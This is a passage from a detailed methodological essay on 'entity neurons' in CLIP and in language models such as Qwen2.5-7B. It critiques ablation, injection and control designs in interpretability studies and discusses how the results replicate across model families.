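The best-documented person neurons in an artificial network fit this account. They come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, using one network for images and another for text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image network in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and found neurons that, much like the Halle Berry unit, respond to a person or character in photographs, drawings and images of written words. One of them, the Spider-Man neuron, responds to people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider", but also to photographs of spiders.

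Most studies of single neurons look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which can make it seem more selective than it is. To avoid this with their Donald Trump neuron, Goh and colleagues divided its full range of activations, from most negative to most positive, into equal intervals and collected images for each, about 650 in all. They had to search millions of images to fill the most extreme intervals. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron.

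More than 90% of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Images of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated it more weakly.

The 90% figure is the neuron's precision, the share of its strong responses that concern Trump, not the share of Trump images that produce a strong response. Most images produce activations near zero, so any Trump images that the neuron misses would be hard to find among them. The researchers therefore also collected photographs of eleven well-known people giving speeches and measured how strongly each person activated the neuron. It responded more strongly to people they informally judged to be more closely associated with Trump. They compared the neuron to a landscape of associations in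 which Trump is the tallest peak.

Whether such a neuron responds to one person or to several therefore depends on the threshold. Suppose its activation is 35 for Trump and 10 for Pence. With a threshold of 20, it responds only to Trump, but with the threshold of five used for the brain recordings, it responds to both. The weaker response can be useful even when it falls below the threshold. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes the Trump neuron as contributing to the model's representation of Pence. The model doesn't need a separate neuron for Pence if a combination of other neurons identifies him.

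The Trump neuron also had strongly negative activations for some images. The researchers took the top ten image results for "black rights" and for "gay rights", without checking their activations first, and found that they reliably lowered the neuron's activation to between three and six standard deviations below zero. The stability search squares the mean activation, so such a search could assign an entity to a neuron that mainly represents something opposed to it, if no other neuron responded more strongly and steadily.

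CLIP also has a neuron for Barack Obama, which responds more weakly to Michelle Obama. Since this neuron responds to images, the cause may be that the two often appear together, not that they share a surname. In the test proposed earlier for neuron 10941 in Qwen2.5-7B, a weak response to "Michelle Obama" could come from the surname or from her association with Barack Obama. Testing "Joe Biden" would help separate the two explanations, because he is closely associated with Obama but has a different surname.

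Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own, and which ones do seems to depend partly on chance and partly on how often they appear in the training data. The same is true of places. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, but the researchers couldn't find a neuron for the city or break it down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city". So a model can recognise an entity well without having a neuron dedicated to it. A search that always returns a top-ranked neuron would still return one for San Francisco, even though the researchers found no neuron for the city.

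CLIP is an image model, and most of its person neurons come from the last layer before its final output stage. Qwen2.5-7B is a text model, and its entity cells are near the start of the network. The CLIP results therefore show what an entity neuron can respond to when researchers sample its full range of responses, but not what they would find in Qwen.

### A signal that the model knows an entity at all

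A model can also have a signal that generalises over nearly all famous entities and says nothing about which one is present. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals with sparse autoencoders in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. These auxiliary networks rebuild the residual stream vector **x** from a small number of active units:

**x** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + a constant vector

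Each unit, or latent, has an activation *a* and a fixed direction **d**, which isn't the writing vector of an MLP neuron. The activation depends on the whole residual stream, to which many neurons and attention heads may have contributed.

The researchers collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked each model about their attributes. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded everything in between. They then recorded the latents at the last token of each name and gave every latent a separation score:

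separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A latent that is active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The subtraction was reversed to find latents for unknown entities.

To find a latent that works for all kinds of entities, they computed this score separately for players, films, cities and songs and kept the lowest of the four. A latent scoring 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 thus ranks below one scoring 0.60 for every type. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, since these could be responding to something common in all text. The latents with the best minimum scores were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

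The resulting pair of latents distinguishes known names from close variants. The latent for known entities is active at "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the latent for unknown entities is active at "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan". By contrast, the stability search returned the same neuron for most misspellings of Obama's name in Qwen2.5-7B. The two results involve different models and people, so they don't conflict, but they leave open whether the rest of the model processes a misspelled name that still activates an entity cell as a known name.

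The researchers also checked this on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The latents for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, and those for known entities less often.

The latents also affect whether the models refuse to answer. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream, at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that end the user's message. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the direction for unknown entities raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types of entity. Adding the direction for known entities reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent details about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Changing the weights so that nothing could write along the direction for unknown entities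 greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, which makes this a large intervention. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength was the comparison. The result from changing the weights is also useful because it doesn't depend on adding such a large vector.

Part of the effect seems to come from attention. In Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads in later layers move information about an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, and attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the direction for unknown entities at a known name reduced this attention, and adding the direction for known entities increased it. A signal shared by all famous entities can therefore control whether the model recalls anything about Obama, even though it carries no information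 specific to him.

If a neuron helps signal that the model recognizes an entity, reversing it could harm recall about every entity the model knows, so in a test on Obama alone it would look like an entity neuron. Two parts of Yona and colleagues' evidence make this unlikely for most of the neurons they identified. The top neuron differs for nearly every entity, and their injection experiments include a control that activates another entity's neuron, which should work equally well if the neuron only signals recognition.

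Waydo and colleagues considered whether the brain cells in the human recordings might also signal recognition, meaning that a stimulus is recent or familiar, rather than what the stimulus is. In that case, a cell might respond to one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things that the memory system is currently tracking, and what it responds to could change as those things change. A language model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so its neurons can't change in quite the same way, but earlier text can still alter a neuron's response to a name.

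### The same neuron on different text

Testing more entities won't reveal a neuron's responses to things that aren't entities. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes how missing such responses can mislead researchers. Its experiments found the sentences in a dataset that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT's final layer. These sentences often had an obvious pattern in common, which suggested what the neuron represents, but the top sentences from another dataset had a different pattern.

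A small example shows how both patterns can be real. Suppose a neuron adds up two features of a sentence, one for Obama and one for whisking:

| Dataset | Sentence | Obama | Whisking | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Obama arrived in Berlin | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| News | The match ended in a draw | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipes | Whisk the eggs until stiff | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Recipes | Serve cold | 0 | 1 | 1 |

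Someone who saw only the news would call this an Obama neuron, and someone who saw only the recipes would call it a whisking neuron. Both would have read the top sentences correctly, but they would be wrong to assume that the pattern holds for text they hadn't examined.

*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. It also reports that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its BERT activations. Each dataset evidently occupies its own region of the activation space, so the features that vary most, and that determine which sentences rank highest, can differ between datasets. The effect also occurs for linear combinations of neurons, so replacing neurons with directions doesn't automatically avoid it. For entity recognition, excluding latents that are active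 on many random tokens gives some protection, though a latent could still respond to something rare.

The problem may be smaller for some kinds of neuron. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token, and these should promote it in any kind of text. Each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of the many datasets that make up the Pile. But according to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron responds most strongly in only one kind of text.

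The search for entity cells is more exposed to the illusion. Its templates and generic fragments are all short factual phrases, so they would not reveal that a neuron that responds to Obama in English sentences also responds to a common variable name in computer code. The baseball neuron in Pythia, which also responds to "External" in the heading "External Links", shows that such combinations occur.

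Even rare responses of this kind could outnumber the responses to the entity. Suppose Obama's name accounts for one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text and neuron 10941 responds to it every time. If the neuron also responds to one in 10,000 of the other tokens, only about 9% of its responses are to Obama, yet it could still stay inactive for all 199 other entities on the list.

Goh and colleagues' sampling method would work for this too. An experimenter could run Qwen2.5-7B on news, fiction, code and text in several languages, and record every token at which neuron 10941 is active. She could then sample examples from each level of activation, both positive and negative, and have someone who doesn't know the levels label them. If nearly all the strong responses in every dataset were to Obama, and the weaker ones to people such as Biden, the neuron would resemble the Trump neuron in CLIP. If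 the strong responses in code or recipes were unrelated to him, "Obama neuron" would describe only how it behaves in prompts about famous entities.

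## What changing the neuron shows

Even a neuron that responds only to Obama may not affect recall of facts about him, so Yona and colleagues tested whether such neurons matter in Qwen2.5-7B. They reversed a neuron's activation in prompts that name its entity, to see whether the model stops recalling facts about that entity. They also switched the neuron on in prompts that don't name the entity, to see whether the model then recalls those facts.

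### Reversing the Obama neuron

Negative ablation multiplies a neuron's activation *a* by a factor α:

*a* ← α × *a*

The researchers multiplied the neuron's output by a factor α at every token position, lowering α from 1 to −3 in 20 steps. At 1 the output is unchanged, at 0 the neuron contributes nothing, and at −3 its output is three times its usual size in the opposite direction.

They measured recall relative to what the model would guess about a stranger. To get this baseline, they swapped the entity's name for a few unfamiliar names and averaged the log probability of the right answer. They don't print a formula for the score, but their description implies

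retention = (*L* − *L*ᵤ) / (*L*₀ − *L*ᵤ)

where *L* is the log probability of the right answer with the neuron changed, *L*₀ is the same quantity with the neuron left alone, and *L*ᵤ is the baseline for unfamiliar names. A score of 1 means that recall is unchanged, and 0 means that the model does no better than it would for a stranger.

At a factor of −3, which reverses the neuron, the retention score fell from 1.0 to 0.123 for Barack Obama but was 0.996 for Donald Trump. If the model normally gave "Michelle" a probability of 50%, and 0.5% when the question was about a stranger, a score of 0.123 would correspond to a probability of about 0.9%, and a score of 0.996 to about 49%.

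### Removal and reversal

Yona and colleagues present this as evidence that the neuron is necessary for recall about Obama. But a factor of −3 does more than remove the neuron's contribution. Suppose its activation at "Obama" is 5, and other neurons together write another 10 units in the same direction:

| Factor | This neuron writes | Total in that direction | Change from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
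| 1 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| −3 | −15 | −5 | −20 |

If later layers need a total of at least 8 to treat the subject as Obama, silencing the neuron does no harm because the others still reach that total, but reversing it destroys recall. A drop in recall at −3 therefore shows that later layers are sensitive to the direction in which the neuron writes, but the model might recall the fact just as well without the neuron.

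The sweep passes through zero before reaching −3, so it covers the range that matters for necessity, but the researchers quote a changed neuron's score only at −3. The retention at zero would be more informative. Zero isn't always neutral for a gated neuron, so mean ablation, the method used in the Michael Jordan experiment, would also be a useful test. It replaces the activation with the neuron's average over other entities, which removes only what is particular to Obama.

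The comparison with Trump is also weaker than it looks, because multiplication has little effect on a neuron that is nearly inactive. If neuron 10941 has an activation of 5 at "Obama" and 0.1 at "Trump", a factor of −3 changes the first by 20 and the second by 0.4. A retention of 0.996 for Trump is therefore expected even if the neuron detects only the word "Obama". This result confirms that the neuron responds selectively, but it hardly tests whether the neuron's writing vector matters to Obama in particular.

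A stricter comparison would set the activation to the same value, say −15, at the last token of both names. If only recall about Obama got worse, the direction would matter specifically for him. If recall about Trump collapsed too, a vector of this size would probably disrupt recall about anyone.

### The 131 trusted neurons

The researchers then applied negative ablation to all 200 top neurons to decide which to trust, and 131 passed. An appendix lists the automated checks (early-layer position, sensitivity to negative ablation and absence of collapse) but gives no thresholds.

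Since position is one of the checks, nobody can cite the early position of the trusted neurons as separate evidence that the neurons that matter are in early layers. The check can't have excluded many candidates at the deep end, though, because only the neurons for "Power" and "Saw" lie beyond layer 5. The entries in the published list give these pass rates:

| Layer | Top neurons | Trusted | Share |
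|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 59 | 41 | 69% |
| 2 | 62 | 43 | 69% |
| 3 | 35 | 26 | 74% |
| 4 | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 22 and 27 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

All 16 cases in layer 0 fail, which can hardly be chance when about 72% pass in the next five layers. The position check may exclude layer 0. Alternatively, reversing a neuron there may have too little effect, or may also harm other entities.

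It is also unclear how much information the model had about some of the trusted entities to begin with. Yona and colleagues had two PopQA questions for each of the 131 entities. When the question named the entity, Qwen2.5-7B had a correct first token among its top five guesses for only 109 of the 262 questions. These 109 cover 79 entities, so the model failed both questions for the other 52.

If the filter used the same questions, its results for those 52 entities could be unreliable, because the retention score divides by the gap in the right answer's log probability between the real name and an unfamiliar one. Suppose the log probability is −7.0 with the real name and −7.1 with the unfamiliar one. A fall of 0.1 then takes retention from 1 to 0, although the probability falls only from 0.09% to 0.08%. Requiring a minimum gap before scoring an entity would prevent this.

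### Switching the neuron on without the name

The second intervention, injection, tests whether the neuron can stand in for the name. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a question such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" and record the probability of the right answer.
2. Replace the name with a placeholder, which gives "Who is the spouse of X?"
3. At the position of X, set the hidden vector in the neuron's layer to its average over entities, the mean-entity vector. In the pseudocode, this vector contains the activations of the layer's MLP neurons.
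4. Overwrite the activation of the entity's top neuron.

The value written in the last step is

*a* ← *m* + *s* × (*e* − *m*)

where *m* is the neuron's value in the mean-entity vector, *e* is its value when the prompt names the entity, and *s* is a scale. If *m* is 0.5 and *e* is 5.5, a scale of 1 gives 5.5, the same activation as when the model reads the name. A scale of 16 gives 80.5.

The researchers report results for the 109 questions that the model could already answer with the name present. A question counts as a success if the first token of any accepted answer is among the model's top five guesses:

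| What they wrote at X | Successes out of 109 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-entity vector only | 2 | 1.8% |
| Mean-entity vector and another entity's neuron | 2 | 1.8% |
| Mean-entity vector and the entity's own neuron | 69 | 63.3% |

The first control shows that making X look like a typical entity isn't enough. The second suggests that the neurons do more than signal that the model recognises somebody. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the neurons carry information specific to their entities.

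However, the evidence covers a selected group. Of the 200 entities, 131 had a trusted neuron, 79 of those had at least one question the model could answer, and 41 of those passed with a single injected neuron. According to the paper's abstract, activating one neuron is enough "for most entities". That holds for the group of 79, of which 52% passed, but the 41 that passed are only about a fifth of the original 200.

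Yona and colleagues also report that 74 of all 131 trusted entities pass when one neuron is injected. An entity passes if injecting its neuron brings the right answer's probability to at least 30% of what it is with the name present. This percentage must also be at least five points higher than with no injection and with another entity's neuron. If the count of 41 out of 79 uses the same criterion, then 33 of the other 52 entities passed. That would be a pass rate of 63% for entities whose questions the model couldn't answer, compared with 52% for those it could.

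This is possible because the criterion is relative. If the right answer has a probability of only 0.1% with the name present, the injection only has to give it a probability of 0.03%. The results for the 109 answerable questions are therefore a better guide to how often injection restores knowledge.

### Choosing the scale

For each entity, the researchers tried nine scales (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 200) and reported the best. They acknowledge that this may be optimistic.

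At a scale of 200, the neuron is 200 times as far from its average as the entity's name would normally push it, so the later layers receive an input unlike anything that ordinary text produces. A success at such a large scale shows that a large push in the neuron's writing direction can bring up the right answer, but not that the neuron's normal activation would be enough. A success at a scale of 1 would be much closer to showing that, so it would help to know how many of the 69 successes needed the large scales.

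The search could also make the comparison with the controls unfair. The mean-entity control has no scale to search, because it is the same as a scale of zero. For the control with another entity's neuron, the paper doesn't specify whether each neuron got its own search over nine scales or only one attempt. If each got one attempt, with an independent 1.8% chance of success per attempt, nine attempts would have raised the control's success rate to about 15%. That is still far below 63.3%, so an unequal search probably doesn't account for the whole difference. However, this calculation would underestimate the control's success rate if the wrong neurons worked much better at scales the researchers didn't try for them.

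The researchers could settle the matter by reporting the success rate of both kinds of neuron at every scale, or by using a single scale for all entities, which they call an important next step. They could also choose the scale using one question about an entity and test it on the other, at least for the 30 entities for which the model answered both.

The scoring is also lenient. "United" counts as right for the United States even if the model would have gone on to write "United Kingdom". The researchers note that scoring by first tokens can reflect lexical priming, where the injection makes certain words more likely without restoring the fact. The control neurons are scored the same way and succeed only 1.8% of the time, but the leniency would help them little if they came from entities of another kind. A neuron for Paris, for example, is unlikely to bring up first names when the question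 asks for somebody's spouse. Having the model write complete answers would remove the problem.

### Why restored recall doesn't separate an entity from a word

The question "Who is the spouse of X?" lacks only the name, so anything that makes the later layers behave as if the name were there should restore the answer.

A token detector could produce the same result. If neuron 10941 detects only the word "Obama", injection makes it write at X what it normally writes at that word, so later layers can recall the same facts. Copying the token vector for "Obama" to the position of X would probably also work, but that wouldn't be evidence that the token vector represents the man. Input-side controls, such as the tests with Georgia and Phoenix, are still needed to tell whether the neuron represents the person or only detects the word.

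Injection would be more informative for names with a common last word. Michael Jackson has a trusted neuron, number 1224 in layer 2. If it only detected "Jackson", injecting it should bring up facts about other Jacksons at least some of the time. If injecting it reliably brought up facts about the singer, the neuron would have to carry information about "Michael" too, though it could still be a detector of the full name. The same test would work for Will Smith.

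Entities that share a top neuron allow a stricter test. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share one, so their injections differ only in how strongly they activate it. The question "When was X founded?" has different answers for the city and the football club. If injection favoured the same answer at every strength, the neuron alone couldn't be enough to identify both.

For a question about Obama, the neuron of another president is a better control than the neuron of a city, because it would also make first names and political terms more likely. The experimenter should then check which answer the model gives. If Abraham Lincoln's neuron made the model answer "Mary" to the question about X's spouse, that would show that these neurons select among presidents, and that the wrong neurons don't score low just because they fail to produce a sensible answer.

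Testing more relations would also help. Yona and colleagues already compiled a suitable list for Obama in an exploratory fact-editing experiment. They trained a vector to add at his name so that the model would give a different spouse, while trying to preserve six other facts: his birthplace, party, office, a daughter's name, his vice president and a book title. The vector can change the model's state in any direction, so this experiment doesn't test neuron 10941. But anyone could reverse the neuron and measure recall of all seven facts, or choose the injection scale using three of them and test it on the other four.

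### Comparing the neuron with matched neurons

The study reports no random-neuron control, so none of these tests shows whether reversing some other neuron would have done as much damage. The stability search favours neurons that are strongly active at the name, and scaling a neuron by −3 changes the residual stream by four times the neuron's normal write. Some unrelated neurons in layer 2 may also be strongly active at "Obama", and reversing one of those could harm recall just because the change is large.

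In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (October 2026), Zhao, Sun and colleagues asked models that accept speech to judge whether a speaker describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. They looked for MLP neurons that were active more often for one group than for the other, selected the top 0.5% of each model's neurons, and silenced them by setting their gates to zero.

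For each selected set, they also silenced 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. In Kimi-Audio, which has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons each, silencing one set of "healthy" neurons turned 88% of the correct "healthy" judgements into "impaired". Silencing a random set did this to 16% on average. Across five models, 7 of the 24 selected sets had significantly larger effects than their random sets.

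Random neurons are a weak comparison if the selected ones are unusually active. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the eight sets with the strongest effects and compared each with 20 other sets, matched in each layer for how often the neurons were active and for their average gate activation. Six of the eight still stood out. One of the two that didn't was a set of "impaired" neurons in Qwen3-Omni-30B. Most of its matched sets shifted the model's judgements further, and in the opposite direction.

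Their significance test treats the selected set as one more draw and asks whether it looks like the others. If *x* is the effect of the selected set, and the *K* control sets have mean *ȳ* and standard deviation *s*, then

*t* = (*x* − *ȳ*) / (*s* × √(1 + 1/*K*))

The same design would suit neuron 10941. The control neurons should come from layer 2 and have a similar activation and write size at "Obama", where write size is the activation multiplied by the length of the writing vector. Random controls would be especially misleading for a single neuron, because most neurons in a layer may write very little at any given name.

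Suppose reversing 20 such neurons one at a time gives an average retention of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The Obama neuron's retention of 0.123 then gives a *t* of about −16, far beyond the threshold of about ±2.1 for 20 controls. If the controls instead average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.30, *t* is only −1.6, and the neuron isn't clearly different from other strongly active neurons.

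This test must account for how much the controls vary. When Zhao and colleagues instead compared a set's effect on each recording with the average effect of the random sets, 75% to 95% of the random sets came out as significant. Any two sets of neurons differ a little on almost every input, and with enough inputs such a difference looks reliable. Testing the Obama neuron on hundreds of prompts would therefore still require control neurons.

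They also had the models judge whether the speaker was male or female, as a control task. Silencing the four sets with the strongest effects left these judgements unchanged. The equivalent for an entity neuron would be to check that reversing it doesn't affect other tasks that use Obama's name, such as copying or spelling it. A token detector that the model uses for many purposes might fail this test.

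Another of their results is relevant to injection. When they pushed the neurons towards their average values for one group, the judgements shifted steadily, but no more than when they pushed in random directions by the same amount. So their evidence for selective influence comes from silencing neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, an experimenter could add random vectors at X, matching the length of the injected vectors at each of the nine scales. Random vectors are unlikely to make the model name Obama's wife, but they would show how often a large push makes it produce a common first token.

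### One neuron or several

In the injection experiment, Yona and colleagues also compared the top neuron with the top five. One neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities, and five were enough for 42.

The other neurons may still matter despite this result, because the extra four may have been poor choices. They are the next best by stability score, and in the pseudocode they come from the same layer as the first. The score doesn't measure how much a neuron affects recall. It also rates each neuron separately, so it could select five neurons that all write nearly the same thing.

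Rating neurons separately can also miss important ones. Suppose two neurons each write enough to identify Obama. Silencing either one lowers retention from 1 to 0.95, but silencing both lowers it to 0.20. A search that tests neurons one at a time would discard both, because it would measure a loss of only 0.05 for each.

Interactions like this occur in real models. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, intervened on pairs of components in GPT2-small and subtracted the two separate effects from the joint effect:

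interaction = effect of A and B together − effect of A − effect of B

The result, which would be zero if the effects added up, was clearly positive or negative for several pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers. The experiments used prompts that test for gender bias, so they don't show how common such interactions are when models recall facts about entities.

Testing every combination is impossible. A model with 530,000 neurons has more than 10²⁶ possible sets of five. Yan and colleagues instead give every component a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and mix two versions of its output:

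output = (1 − *w*) × normal output + *w* × output from an altered prompt

Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to maximise the effect on the model's behaviour. A penalty gradually pushes each weight to 0 or 1 and limits how many remain at 1. On a gender-bias test with GPT2-medium, the selected set had a larger effect than the components that scored best individually. Its effect came close to that of a set chosen by greedy search, which adds one component at a time and retests the rest after each addition, but the gradient method ran 229 times faster.

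Their "MLP neurons" are entries in an MLP block's output vector, so the results don't transfer directly to hidden units such as neuron 10941. But the method could also search hidden units. For Obama, the altered prompt could replace his name with another president's, and the objective could reward reduced recall of facts about him and penalise any reduction for other people.

Limiting the search to one neuron would show whether it picks neuron 10941, and raising the limit to five would show how much the best single neuron leaves out. The experimenter would have to measure both results on facts that the search hadn't used, because an optimiser can probably find a few neurons among half a million that damage the answers to any small set of questions.

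## The same search in fine-tuned models and other model families

Neuron 10941 is from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Yona and colleagues repeated the search and the causal tests in six more: an instruction-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a later Qwen model and four models from other developers. The instruction-tuned copy has almost the same entity cells as the original. In the other five models, fewer of the top neurons passed the tests.

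### An instruction-tuned copy

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is Qwen2.5-7B with further training to follow instructions. The search returned the same neuron in both models for 190 of the 200 entities, including neuron 10941 for Obama. For nine of the other ten, the new top neuron is in a different layer. Reversing a neuron again harmed recall about its own entity much more than recall about the control. In the instruct model, 123 neurons passed the trust filter, compared with 131 in the base model. The two trusted sets could have anywhere from 54 to 123 entities in common, so they may differ more than these totals suggest.

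The matches for 190 of the 200 entities are evidence that the cells survive fine-tuning. The Instruct model started from the base model's weights, including those of neuron 10941, so the matches don't show that the same cells developed independently in a second model. If one of about 530,000 neurons were chosen at random for each entity in two unrelated models, we would expect about 0.0004 matches among 200 entities, so the 190 matches come from the shared weights.

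Yona and colleagues also cite this stability as a sign that the cells encode an entity's identity and not a pattern of tokens. But the Instruct model would inherit a detector for the word "Obama" in the same way. A baseline from ordinary neurons would make the figure of 190 easier to interpret. An experimenter could pick neurons at random from the first six layers and measure how closely their activations on the same text agree between the two models. If nearly all of them agree closely, the stability of the entity cells is what one would expect of any neuron after light fine-tuning.

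Longer training can change which neurons respond most to an input even while the model's behaviour stays the same. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code-writing model, through two trillion tokens of pretraining. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", Wilam recorded the 5% of MLP neurons that responded most to it at each checkpoint. The model's predictions stopped improving within the first 4% of training for the 16 elements where Wilam could measure this, but the sets of neurons for all 169 were still changing at the end.

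Wilam also took some of the sets from the 4% mark and removed their neurons from the finished model. Only 14% of these neurons still belonged to the current sets, and removing them was not clearly more harmful than removing random neurons. The sets changed more slowly in a branch of the run with a falling learning rate, but the mix of training data changed at the same time, so the cause is unclear. Wilam cites a similar result for facts in a 7-billion-parameter model, where the 1% of neurons that matter most changed between checkpoints.

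If Qwen2.5-7B drifted like this, neuron 10941 may have become Obama's top neuron long after the model first learned about him, and another trillion tokens of pretraining might replace it with another neuron. Instruction tuning normally uses far fewer tokens, which may be why it left the map almost unchanged. However, each of Wilam's sets contains about 7,400 neurons, and a single top-ranked neuron could be more or less stable than a set of that size.

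### Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B comes from a separate training run, so its neuron numbers have no relation to those of Qwen2.5-7B. Yona and colleagues found top neurons for all 200 entities, again mostly in early layers. The total of 200 is not evidence for entity cells, since the search returns a neuron for any name. They give details for six entities:

| Entity | Top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B | Top neuron in Qwen3-8B | Causal checks in Qwen3-8B |
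|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Layer 2, neuron 10941 | Layer 0, neuron 2883 | Weak injection |
| Donald Trump | Layer 1, neuron 11948 | Layer 3, neuron 9290 | Successful injection |
| Paris | Layer 1, neuron 231 | Layer 2, neuron 10547 | None noted |
| London | Layer 2, neuron 17407 | Layer 0, neuron 3037 | Strong drop when reversed |
| Beijing | Layer 2, neuron 9567 | Layer 4, neuron 5431 | Strong drop when reversed |
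| Tokyo | Layer 1, neuron 188 | Layer 3, neuron 223 | Drop when reversed |

All twelve neurons are in layers 0 to 4, but no entity has its neuron in the same layer in both models. The London neuron in Qwen3-8B is in layer 0 and matters for recall, whereas no top neuron in that layer passed the trust filter in Qwen2.5-7B. But it may well detect the word "London" rather than the city.

A stricter filter left 42 of the 200 entities. It requires a trusted neuron and a pass on what Yona and colleagues call "entity-pass@5", which probably means that the right answer is among the model's top five guesses when the question names the entity. If so, the comparable figure for Qwen2.5-7B is 79. Injecting the right neuron still worked better than the controls in Qwen3-8B, but by a smaller and less consistent margin.

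The results for altered names are weaker too. Most variants of Obama's name led to what Yona and colleagues describe as closely related neurons in early layers, whereas in Qwen2.5-7B most led to exactly the same neuron. To show that the neurons are closely related, one would have to compare their activations or writing vectors, because similar neuron numbers would not be evidence of it.

The standard ablation example, Obama with Trump as the control, was noisy in Qwen3-8B, so Yona and colleagues showed London with Paris as the control, which gave a cleaner separation. They disclose the substitution, but it weakens the evidence. Because they chose the London example for its clean result, it shows only that at least one such case exists, whereas an example chosen in advance would give a rough idea of what to expect from other entities.

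If reversing a neuron never had an entity-specific effect, but noise made 5% of pairs look clean, someone who tried 20 pairs would have a 64% chance of finding at least one clean pair (1 − 0.95²⁰). The drops for Beijing and Tokyo make it unlikely that noise alone produced the London result. But even the London result was less clean than the Obama result in Qwen2.5-7B. Plotting the retention scores of all 200 entities at a factor of −3 would remove the need to choose an example.

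### Four other families

The remaining models are OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral AI, and OpenLLaMA-7B, an open reproduction of Meta's original Llama. For each one, Yona and colleagues started with the same 200 entities and counted how many passed each test. The table adds Qwen2.5-7B for comparison, and the percentages for injection are calculated from their counts:

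| Model | Trusted neurons | Passed injection | Share of trusted neurons | Share of all 200 entities | Form robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 57% | 37.5% | No overall rate |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 62% | 11.5% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 13% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 13% | 2.5% | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 36% | 6% | 30% |

Trusted neurons are those that passed the filter based on negative ablation. The injection counts are for the five top-ranked neurons together, at the best scale for each entity, so Qwen2.5-7B has 75 successes here instead of the 74 it has with one neuron. Form robustness is the share of attempts in which a misspelling, acronym or translation led to exactly the same top neuron as the original name.

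OLMo-7B's trusted neurons passed the injection test about as often as Qwen2.5-7B's, but OLMo has so few of them that only 11.5% of the 200 entities passed both tests. Trusted neurons are equally scarce in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and seven out of eight of them also failed injection. Chance is unlikely to explain this lower pass rate. With 40 neurons, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's pass rate is about 5% to 26%, while OLMo's is about 46% to 76%.

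The scoring could explain part of the difference in success rates, because the relative criterion for injection is easier to meet when the model is unlikely to answer correctly without it. If OLMo-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B can answer fewer of the questions than the other two models, their success rates could be higher for that reason alone. Yona and colleagues reported separate results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions it could answer, and doing the same for every family would remove this doubt.

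The form robustness figures come from only ten attempts per kind of alteration, too few to rank the models. Even 30% is far more than unrelated neurons would produce by chance, but token detectors could account for some of the matches. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest form robustness and the joint lowest injection rate, while OLMo-7B has the highest injection rate and the joint lowest form robustness. Evidently, a neuron that responds to several forms of a name cannot always restore recall.

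In OLMo-7B, reversing a neuron reduced recall about its entity but also affected the control entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that OLMo's cells may take part in recall less selectively. Reversing an inactive neuron does little, so the neuron was probably active somewhere in the control's prompt. If it was active at the control's name, it is used for more than one entity. But the intervention covers every token position, so the neuron could also have been active at an ordinary word such as "Fact" or "of". Reversing the neuron only at the last token of the name would distinguish these two cases.

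### Early layers in every model?

According to the paper's abstract, the top neurons "cluster predominantly in early layers" in all seven models. The appendix, however, describes the distributions in the four models outside the Qwen family as generally broader and deeper, and concludes that the early-layer pattern is not uniform across families.

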